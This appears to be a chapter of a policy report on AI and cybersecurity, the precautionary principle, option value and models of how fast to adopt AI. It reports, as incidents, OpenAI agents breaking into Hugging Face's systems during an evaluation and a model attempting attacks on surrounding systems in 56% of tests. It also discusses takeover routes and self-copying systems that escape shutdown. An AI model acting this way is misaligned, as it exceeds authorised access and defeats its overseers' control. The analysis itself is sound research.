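Neither side can find more than N. The table shows what happens when the software has 100 flaws and both sides improve equally.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so better tools help attackers. Later, defenders have found so many flaws that few are left for attackers to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. They think the defenders would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources. They do not expect missile defence to follow this pattern.

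In the software model, defenders fix every flaw they find, and nobody adds new ones. Real defenders may leave some of those flaws open and introduce others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result matters only if companies invest in defence. Leading technology firms do, but organisations further behind may face better-equipped attackers without improving their own defences.

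In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier finds that the programs AI writes for people who don't understand security are generally full of vulnerabilities. He adds that AI is getting better at writing secure code, and that defenders would gain an enormous advantage if it could do so reliably.

Buterin hopes to achieve this through *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. He expects AI-assisted proofs to become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity, according to Inabinet's *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (2026). But a proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, as MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin* (2026) notes. A program can be proven to meet its specification and still leak a password if the specification doesn't cover password leaks.

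The model may also be too pessimistic about defence because it assumes that the two sides find the same flaws only by chance. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that more defence eventually wins. Its model compares the harm from one more unit of offensive AI with the protection from one more unit of defensive AI. Offensive AI can also make existing defences less effective, and this effect grows as more defensive AI is deployed. An extra dollar could therefore help the attacker more than the defender, even after heavy spending on defence.

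### AI that finds software flaws

Finding a flaw is the same task whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it, so the rule is hard to apply to AI that finds flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

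AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported higher results again. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10. In February AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models exceeded this trend, though AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster one.

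The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated a model called Astra as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI was assessing its own model, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate a finding that delayed the release.

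These tests measure attack, so they can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. AISI says that defenders have also reported significant advances in finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation, records the sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the capability is harmless, because OpenAI had built safeguards against cyber misuse into its models.

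### Giving defenders access first

A laboratory that improves its general models can't easily avoid building one that is skilled at cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that these skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy. The rule is then little help in deciding what to build, but it can still help in deciding who gets the model first.

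OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

Some levels of access help defenders far more than others. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports test results for an earlier generation of models. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests connected with advanced cybersecurity work, compared with 2% for the Daybreak Blue version and 1.5% for the standard model. On this measure, defenders using Daybreak Blue got hardly any more help than ordinary customers.

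Early access also does little for defenders who can't pay for it. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it announced an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. On its Daybreak page, OpenAI commits $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others. Open-source code makes up an estimated 70–90% of modern software, and small teams with limited money maintain many of the projects, so repairs there could protect many users. Fortune reports that OpenAI also sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, which gives the company a reason to define "defender" broadly.

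There is little evidence that early access gets flaws fixed. OpenAI says Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws during one evaluation and that the company was reporting them to the software's maintainers. *Path to Astra* does not give the number of flaws that defenders repaired with the model. Money spent and flaws found are poor substitutes for that number, because a flaw stays dangerous until users install the repair.

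Restricting customers' access also doesn't restrict the developer, which always has the model first. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later tested whether its models would attack surrounding systems when given very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

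### What a head start is worth

Suppose that attackers need 10 days with a new model to exploit a flaw, and defenders need 60 days with it to find and patch the same flaw. If everyone gets the model on the same day, users are exposed from day 10 to day 60. If the defenders get it 45 days early, they finish on the attackers' day 15, and the exposure lasts 5 days. In general:

Exposure = patching time − exploitation time − head start

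When the result is negative, the exposure is zero. The table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Head start | Time to patch | Time to exploit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model together | 0 days | 60 days | 10 days | 50 days |
| Defenders get it early | 45 days | 60 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| Defenders patch slowly | 45 days | 120 days | 10 days | 65 days |
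| The model leaks | 15 days | 60 days | 10 days | 35 days |
| Attackers get a rival model | 20 days | 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| No head start, but faster patching | 0 days | 30 days | 10 days | 20 days |

Slow patching does the most damage. The average patching time doesn't show which organisations are most at risk, since a cloud company might install a patch in three days and a hospital in two hundred. Publishing the patch can put the hospital in more danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes.

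Leaks can happen without theft. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a patient attacker can keep trying. OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse, which may make this harder.

Rival models may be the hardest problem to control. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by May AISI had found that GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level. A rival model ends defenders' head start only if attackers can use the model. Equally strict access rules at every leading laboratory would therefore preserve some of the head start, but an open-weight model with the same abilities would end it.

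*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) reports Drew Breunig's argument that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays to run it, defenders have to spend more on the search than attackers do. AISI's results support the premise, since Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at the largest budget AISI tried. But Schneier notes that once a flaw is patched, attackers can never use it again. One patch to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, so users can share a cost that none of them could bear alone.

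A head start also expires, and the developer has to arrange another for the next model, whereas faster patching keeps working. Someone who wants to favour defence may therefore do more good by helping hospitals and small software projects install patches faster than by paying for a longer period of restricted access.

### Shields that help aggressors

Few technologies are purely defensive, and a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to attackers too. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that governments are believed to stockpile zero days. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four of them. A government with early access to a flaw-finding model could repair its own systems and keep quiet about the same flaws in everyone else's. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring everyone with early access to report the flaws they find, but they would struggle to enforce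 this rule against a state.

Defensive technology can also make aggression safer. A country that can stop most incoming missiles has less reason to fear retaliation, so it may be readier to strike first. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) describes a related problem with partial progress towards stronger defence. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When attack has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. States do worst between these extremes, where they must arm heavily to deter each other.

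Moving from a world that strongly favours attack to one that favours it only slightly could therefore leave both states worse off. The model covers wars between two states, so it has little bearing on criminals, because nobody deters them by building up an equal arsenal.

The most serious objection for people worried about superintelligence is that defence may fail against an AI far more capable than its opponents. Buterin considers three ways AI could take over, by hacking computers, creating a plague or manipulating people, and proposes a defence against each. A much more capable system might find a fourth way. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does not resolve this problem, since defenders in it catch up only if their own investment grows too.

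Some defences depend less on how capable the attacker is relative to the defender. If a correct proof shows that a program never reveals a key, a cleverer attacker can't make the program reveal it, though he may find a weakness in the hardware or bribe an employee. Air filters work against a virus regardless of who designed it. Manipulation is harder to guard against, because nobody can write a specification for when a person ought to be persuaded. Someone who expects superintelligence soon would therefore need a way to limit or delay it as well as better defences. For this reason, Buterin added a pause on computing power to a programme that began as acceleration.

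## Avoid what cannot be reversed

Any defence can fail. People can learn from a failure and build something better, as aircraft manufacturers did after the Comet crashes, but they may not get a second attempt if they can't repair the damage. Many people therefore think society should be especially careful with steps it cannot reverse. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have developed this idea, known as the precautionary principle, mainly for environmental policy.

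### Three versions of the precautionary principle

The weak version of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Governments endorsed it in the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which covers "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and calls only for cost-effective measures. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) considers this version a truism, but a useful one, because companies sometimes demand proof of harm before they accept any regulation. He thinks governments must still match their response to the evidence. Given weak evidence that a model helps people make pathogens, a government might pay for more tests. As the evidence grew stronger, it might make the developer publish the results, and then restrict access to the model.

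The strong version forbids an activity until somebody proves it safe. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, even if the possible harm is neither serious nor irreversible. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told the US Congress that governments should prevent activities that risk significant damage "unless and until" science shows that the damage will not occur. No developer of general-purpose AI could meet that standard, since nobody can test every use. A milder version, from a classification by Richard Stewart that Sunstein uses, requires the best available technology instead of banning the activity. Under that version, a laboratory could release a model with the best safeguards anyone knew how to build.

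The catastrophe version gives extra weight to the worst outcomes when nobody knows the probabilities. Sunstein defends a form of it in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), partly because people fail to appreciate how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner bases his form on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He applies it only under four conditions: nobody knows anything about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, it requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision so easy that many rival rules would recommend the same thing. Gardiner's version also offers little guidance on pausing AI development, which would require giving up a lot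 and might not work.

Rules for worst cases can also conflict. Suppose an AI system will bring either a gain of 300 or a loss of 200, and rejecting it brings nothing. Maximin favors rejecting the system, because zero is better than −200. *Minimax regret* favors the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest. Here that means approving the system, because rejecting it could miss a gain of 300, while approving it could lose only 200. Some authors base the precautionary principle on maximin and others on minimax regret, so appealing to "precaution against the worst case" doesn't settle which system to build.

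### Whether the strong version forbids everything

Sunstein's main objection to the strong version is that it gives no guidance at all. His argument has three steps:

1. The strong version forbids any step that might cause harm, unless someone proves the step safe.
2. Regulating a technology and leaving it alone are both steps that might cause harm.
3. So the strong version forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

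Slow approval of medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs but keeps good drugs from other patients, some of whom die. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A rule against anything that might cause harm would stop a hospital from using a diagnostic program until it was proven never to harm a patient, but it would also stop the hospital from relying on doctors who sometimes miss a tumour.

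Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle seems to guide decisions only because people consider some of the risks and overlook the rest. They notice what they might lose by adopting a new technology more than what they lose by doing without it, and they tend to assume that nature is harmless.

Some defenders of the precautionary principle reply that it should ignore risks below a minimum standard of evidence. Steel points out that this doesn't help when the precaution itself has harmful effects that meet the standard. His own answer is proportionality, which a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews breaks into two requirements. *Consistency* means a version of the principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. *Efficiency* means it must prefer cheaper precautions to more expensive ones.

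Steel applies this to a carbon tax. He argues that climate change could severely harm many millions of people, whereas an effective tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1–3.5% by 2050. A rule against risking catastrophe therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it. For AI, the same rule might support three months of safety tests before a release, because such a short delay is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If the tests gave as much protection as a permanent ban, they would be the more efficient choice.

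Proportionality answers Sunstein's objection when one side of the choice is plainly worse than the other. But the reviewer complains that Steel never defines "catastrophic" or explains how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one, and people disagree about both questions when the subject is AI. Someone who expects advanced AI to prevent the next great pandemic could also call a long pause catastrophic. The rule would then recommend both pausing and not pausing, so the consistency requirement would rule it out for this decision. Steel would allow a different version of the rule for a different context, but someone would still have to choose which version to use.

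### The proactionary principle

Max More proposed a rival rule in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). He based it largely on a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. Because he places a high value on the freedom to innovate, he puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology. Under his rule, decision-makers should count the opportunities a restriction destroys as fully as the harms it prevents, and treat natural risks on the same basis as technological ones. They should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They may consider a restriction only if the harm is both severe and reasonably probable, and they must reconsider it later.

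More argues that earlier societies would have had no electricity, X-rays or chlorinated water if they had applied the precautionary principle widely. He also thinks people learn by acting, so a ban stops them from finding out whether their fears were justified. But his preference for compensation and repair over prohibition assumes that repair will still be possible. He gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones, but he also puts immediate threats ahead of distant ones and more certain threats ahead of less certain ones, so a small chance of permanently losing control of AI could come near the bottom of his list.

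When nobody has good evidence, the decision depends entirely on who bears the burden of proof. A new system stays in the laboratory under the strong precautionary principle and goes on sale under More's principle. It is often easier to find out whether anyone could undo a mistake than whether the mistake will happen, so early on it is more useful to consider reversibility than to look for proof of safety or harm.

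### Physical, economic and political irreversibility

In one sense everything is irreversible. As Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, puts it, someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. A useful definition has to specify what people would want to restore and how long they could wait for it. A change is irreversible over a given period if nobody will be able to restore the earlier range of choices within that period. There are three possible reasons:

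- *Physical irreversibility*: no known action would restore the earlier choices at any price. Nobody can bring back an extinct species.
- *Economic irreversibility*: people know how to go back, but it would cost more than they can bear. Some of the cost is *sunk*, meaning that they have already spent the money and cannot recover it.
- *Political irreversibility*: society could afford to go back, but the people with the authority to do so refuse or cannot agree, often because those who benefit from the change can block them.

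*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives nuclear power as an example of economic irreversibility. Heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But naval engineers developed light-water reactors for submarines, private companies followed, and other designs fell behind. Funding research on a neglected alternative can make it cheaper to switch later. Another option in Gans's model is to improve the leading technology until it would be worth using even if its suspected harm turned out to be real. This works because the model puts an upper limit on the harm, so it would be a dangerous policy for a technology that might cause human extinction.

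Political irreversibility can grow without anyone intending it. Genus and Stirling recount Collingridge's argument that competition narrows choices because rival firms or countries race to perfect the same design and stop exploring others. Experts whose careers depend on that design can then protect it from criticism.

Releasing an open-weight model comes closest to being physically irreversible. The developer can take down its own copy, but it has no known way to find and delete every copy others have downloaded. Users can still switch to another model easily, so the release need not create economic dependence. The harm may also fade even if the copies remain, for instance if defenders patch all the flaws the model can find.

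Dependence on AI in essential services is mainly an economic problem. A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations could go back to human schedulers, but after ten years the schedulers may have left and nobody may have trained replacements. The problem becomes political if the hospital's owners have committed the savings elsewhere and refuse to pay for the change. Gans cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman on how hard it may become to scale back the use of AI. Dependence usually builds slowly, though, so managers have time to limit it. They could keep some trained staff and regularly practise working without the system, which would cost money every year but would keep it possible to go back to human schedulers.

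A self-sustaining system, one that could obtain computing power and copy itself without human help, might become irreversible in stages. While people can still find the machines and switch them off, the obstacle is economic, because shutting down a data centre also stops everything else running there. The obstacle becomes political if the machines are in several countries whose governments disagree about a shutdown, and physical if copies are running on machines that nobody can find. Switching the system off successfully today therefore doesn't show that anyone could do so next month.

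### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Irreversibility alone does not justify caution. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible too. *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, by the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), explains when irreversibility does matter. In their example, as Sunstein describes it, the authorities can preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging, and they do not yet know all the costs and benefits. If they preserve the forest, they can still log it later, but logging cannot be undone. They should therefore subtract the value of the lost choice from the expected benefits of logging.

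*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Fisher later gave three conditions for adding it to the value of the reversible alternative. People must be uncertain about future costs and benefits, they must have some chance of learning more over time, and at least one alternative must be irreversible.

Suppose a laboratory can deploy an AI system now or wait a year. As an illustration, deploying now yields 10 in the first year, and after that either +100 with probability 0.7 or −200 with probability 0.3. If the laboratory waits, it loses the first 10 but can still decide whether to deploy.

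| Situation | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment is irreversible and waiting reveals the outcome | 10 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 20 | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 |
| Deployment is irreversible and waiting teaches nothing | 20 | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 |
| The laboratory can undo deployment at no cost | 10 + 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 80 | 70 at most |

Waiting is worth 70 if it reveals the outcome, because the laboratory then deploys a good system and abandons a bad one. It is worth only 10 if the laboratory learns nothing, so the option value is 60. Someone who ignored the option value would compare 20 for deploying now with 10 for waiting, and deploy immediately. Subtracting the option value from the value of deployment lowers it to −40, so waiting is better by 50.

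Waiting can be the better choice even if the laboratory might learn nothing from it. If waiting has a probability *q* of revealing the outcome, it is worth 10 + 60*q*, which is more than 20 whenever *q* is above one in six. If the laboratory can withdraw a bad system at a loss of *c*, deploying now is worth 80 − 0.3*c*. A wait that is certain to reveal the outcome is worth 70, so deploying now is better only if *c* is below about 33.

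The calculations for reversible deployment also assume that the laboratory discovers the problem before the loss of 200 occurs. A company may be able to withdraw a product in an hour, but that doesn't help if the product does all its damage in the first minute. Anyone calling a deployment reversible should first check how soon they would notice the harm and how quickly they could stop it.

### When only use reveals the harm

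Waiting has option value only if people learn something while they wait. For example, outside researchers may find new ways to test a model, or a similar system may fail elsewhere. Gans assumes in his main model that nobody discovers whether a technology is harmful until people use it. If that is true of a particular AI system, leaving it unused for a year corresponds to the second row of the table, and deploying it is better than waiting.

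The laboratory could also start with a trial, deploying the system to a tenth of the intended users, from whom it can never be withdrawn. The trial has an expected value of 2, a tenth of 20. If it reveals the outcome, the laboratory can then make the right decision for everyone else, which has an expected value of 63, nine tenths of 70. The whole plan then has an expected value of 65, compared with 20 for deploying to everyone at once.

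But a small trial may fail to reveal the harm. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting a harmful technology's harm equals the share of the economy that uses it. A trial in one tenth of the economy would therefore miss the harm nine times out of ten. If no harm appeared, the probability that the technology was harmful would fall only from 30% to about 28%. The laboratory would go ahead, and the whole plan would be worth about 16, which is less than the 20 from deploying to everyone immediately.

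The value of a trial depends on the kind of harm. If a diagnostic program misreads scans, a few hospitals could discover this by checking its results. But a trial in those hospitals would reveal little about the danger of every hospital in the country relying on the same program, which could fail everywhere on the same day.

### The people who die waiting

A patient who dies before a treatment becomes available suffers an irreversible loss. Sunstein recognises that there are often irreversible losses on both sides, and economists have had the same argument about climate change. The American judge Richard Posner argued that modest emission cuts now would buy an option to limit warming more cheaply later. Others replied that money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered either, and that this is a reason to wait. Fisher concluded that theory alone could not show whether uncertainty is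 a reason to invest sooner or later.

The calculation should count the deaths caused by delay at full weight. In the example, they would increase the gain from the first year of deployment. If that gain were above 60 instead of 10, deploying now would be better even if deployment were irreversible and waiting were certain to reveal the outcome. An AI system that found a cure for a common fatal disease might easily pass this threshold.

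Option value measures how far today's decision limits later ones. A regulator can refuse to approve a diagnostic program this year and approve it next year, or approve it now and withdraw approval later. Patients may die if the regulator chooses wrongly, but the regulator can reverse either choice, so irreversibility gives little reason to prefer delay. The regulator should mainly compare how many patients each decision would save.

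Waiting can also close off choices. In a pandemic, a vaccine that arrives a year late cannot prevent the first wave, and by then the virus may have spread too widely to eliminate. A laboratory that expects a competitor to release an equivalent system next month also keeps few choices open by holding back its own.

The case for waiting is stronger when only the decision to go ahead is final. A developer that withholds the weights of a model capable of designing both drugs and pathogens can publish them next year, but if it publishes them now it can't get them back. Meanwhile, drug researchers could use the model on the developer's servers, so patients would lose much less from the delay.

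## Go no faster than harms can be learned about

Waiting is only worthwhile if people learn something from it, so one rule is to expand the use of a technology no faster than people can find out whether it does harm. The right pace then depends on whether evidence about harm comes with time or only from using the technology.

### When time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models the case where people learn about harms as time passes. In the model, an economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster that damages every sector using it, and some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of language models after finding that they harm learning. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but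 each year without one makes it less likely.

A sector should adopt the new technology once:

Extra output now > chance of a disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

As years pass without a disaster, more sectors meet this condition, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption usually begins slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming.

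In the main example, the chance that a disaster is coming is 20%. If one is, it arrives after 20 years on average, leaves half of the affected sectors stuck with the new technology, and does damage worth one to five times each sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has fallen to about 8%. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

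In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, they assume damage grows with capability, since a system that writes more persuasive text also writes more persuasive disinformation. Second, most of the benefits of a fast-improving technology lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small share of them. However, faster improvement can speed up adoption in the early years, because the old technology soon falls behind. The result can also reverse in sectors where the technology would still do more good than harm after a disaster.

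Companies left to themselves adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform might profit from AI-written disinformation that does great harm to democracy. A government could correct this by taxing AI more heavily in the more dangerous sectors, or by banning it there until a set date.

The weakest assumption is that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose it mainly for simplicity, though they argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads everywhere. They acknowledge that nobody has good estimates of the numbers, so the 40-year figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for AI.

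### When the evidence comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes this assumption and often arrives at the opposite advice. In this model, as in his model of the direction of innovation, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose full use of an AI system gains 100 a year if the system is harmless and loses 200 a year if it is harmful, and a regulator thinks it has a 40% chance of being harmful. The first year of full use has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, but it shows whether the system is harmful. If the regulator can then withdraw a harmful system, the second year has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the two years together are worth 40. A regulator who ignored learning would reject the system because of the expected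 loss in the first year. Learning raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from one in three to one in two.

If nobody can withdraw the system once it is launched, a regulator should often allow it in part of the economy first and expand after a year if no harm appears. At a 30% chance of harm, launching everywhere at once is worth 20, but launching in 58% of the economy first is worth 30. At a 35% chance, launching everywhere is worth −10 and never launching is worth 0, but launching in 46% of the economy first is worth 10. The prospect of learning therefore leads an optimistic regulator to start with a smaller launch, and a mildly pessimistic one to allow a partial launch instead of none. At a 40% chance, the regulator should still keep the system out.

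Learning that needs only time, which Gans calls "lab learning", never gives a reason to adopt sooner. It makes an optimistic regulator wait if adoption is irreversible, and otherwise changes nothing.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products that work the same way in use as in the laboratory, as many drugs do, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Generative AI might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but over several years it might also give them personal tuition. A test lasting a few weeks would miss both effects.

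AI companies practise a version of learning by use called *iterative deployment*, in which they release increasingly capable systems and use their experience with each one to prepare the next. This works well for harms that appear quickly, such as false answers, but badly when the next system can do something its predecessors couldn't. No model could complete AISI's expert-level cyber exercises before April 2025, so companies could learn little from earlier chatbots about how people might misuse a model that can. Iterative deployment also works badly for slow harms. If a company releases a new model every few months and schools need three years to notice that pupils are learning less, many more models will have reached classrooms by then.

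### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn more about both by scaling it up and as time passes. In each period, a company decides how far to scale it up, and can never scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator. It also takes more risk than society would want, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

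The regulator could respond with taxes, a permanent cap or many other policies. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour an *adaptive speed limit*, a maximum scale for each period that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the limit at the scale she would choose if she ran the technology herself. The company can do as it likes below the limit and pays nothing.

According to their first theorem, no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much risk it is willing to take. In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and no policy can then beat the regulator's own choice. If the company knows more, it might stop below the limit. A company that is too willing to take risks will do this only when even it thinks the evidence looks bad, so stopping is good for society too.

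The second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. Some combinations of a limit with taxes and subsidies offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator could later do better by changing them. A company that foresees the change can alter its behaviour to influence it. This problem matters because governments can rarely bind their successors.

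A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a limit on use might change over three years. A company wants to put a diagnostic AI system into hospitals, and the regulator can allow it in none, a tenth or all of them. Full use gains 100 a year if the system is harmless and loses 900 if it is harmful. Each year, outside research has a one in three chance of exposing a harmful system. If any hospitals are using the system, their experience has a one in two chance of exposing harm that the research misses. Hospitals can't remove the system once they have it.

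| Year | Chance that the system is harmful, if no harm has come to light | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | No hospitals |
| 2 | 14% | A tenth of hospitals |
| 3 | 5% | All hospitals |

This is the best plan for society, with an expected value of 28. In the first year, it is better to let the researchers work than to risk a trial. By the second year, a trial still has a small expected loss, but the information it provides is worth more than that loss. If the research exposes a harmful system in the first year, the limit stays at zero. If the harm emerges in the second year, the limit stays at a tenth, and those hospitals have to keep the system.

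Suppose the company receives all the gains but bears only a tenth of the losses. Without a limit, it would launch everywhere in the first year, and society's expected loss over the three years would be 300.

Things can still go wrong with the limit in place. In the third year, society would want to stop if the chance of harm were above 10%, but the company would stop only if it were above 53%. If the company's private tests put the chance at 30%, it would launch in every hospital, and the regulator wouldn't know to stop it. Making the company share its tests would help. A speed limit also doesn't help when a company is too cautious, because it can only slow the company down.

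Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that AI needs a speed limit yet. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a pause then looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling up has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also leave open where a limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

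### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Waiting for evidence can be deadly if the technology would save lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, because without superintelligence everyone alive today will die of other causes.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Compared with never building superintelligence, launching it now raises life expectancy if:

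(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success extended people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, it would be true only for risks below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

People could also wait until superintelligence is safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year, while people keep dying of other causes. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m₁* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if people launch as soon as the risk is no higher than:

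(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

The table applies this formula to a risk that starts at 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Immediately | 50% |
| 5% | After 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting longest makes sense when progress is moderate, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. If the risk falls by 5% a year, waiting 60 years would bring it down to about 2%. But life expectancy would be only 336 years, compared with 774 for the best launch date, because most people alive today would die during the wait.

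Bostrom thinks safety work will progress fastest just after developers have built a sufficiently capable system, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment.

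He also considers safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. With such tests, developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. But these tests usually couldn't show whether a risk was 10% or 20%.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation counts only people alive today. Bostrom says so explicitly and leaves future generations to later work. Including them could reverse the advice. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely.

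Häggström also thinks the calculation leaves out what people want. Few would accept a substantial chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and many care about what happens after their own deaths. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

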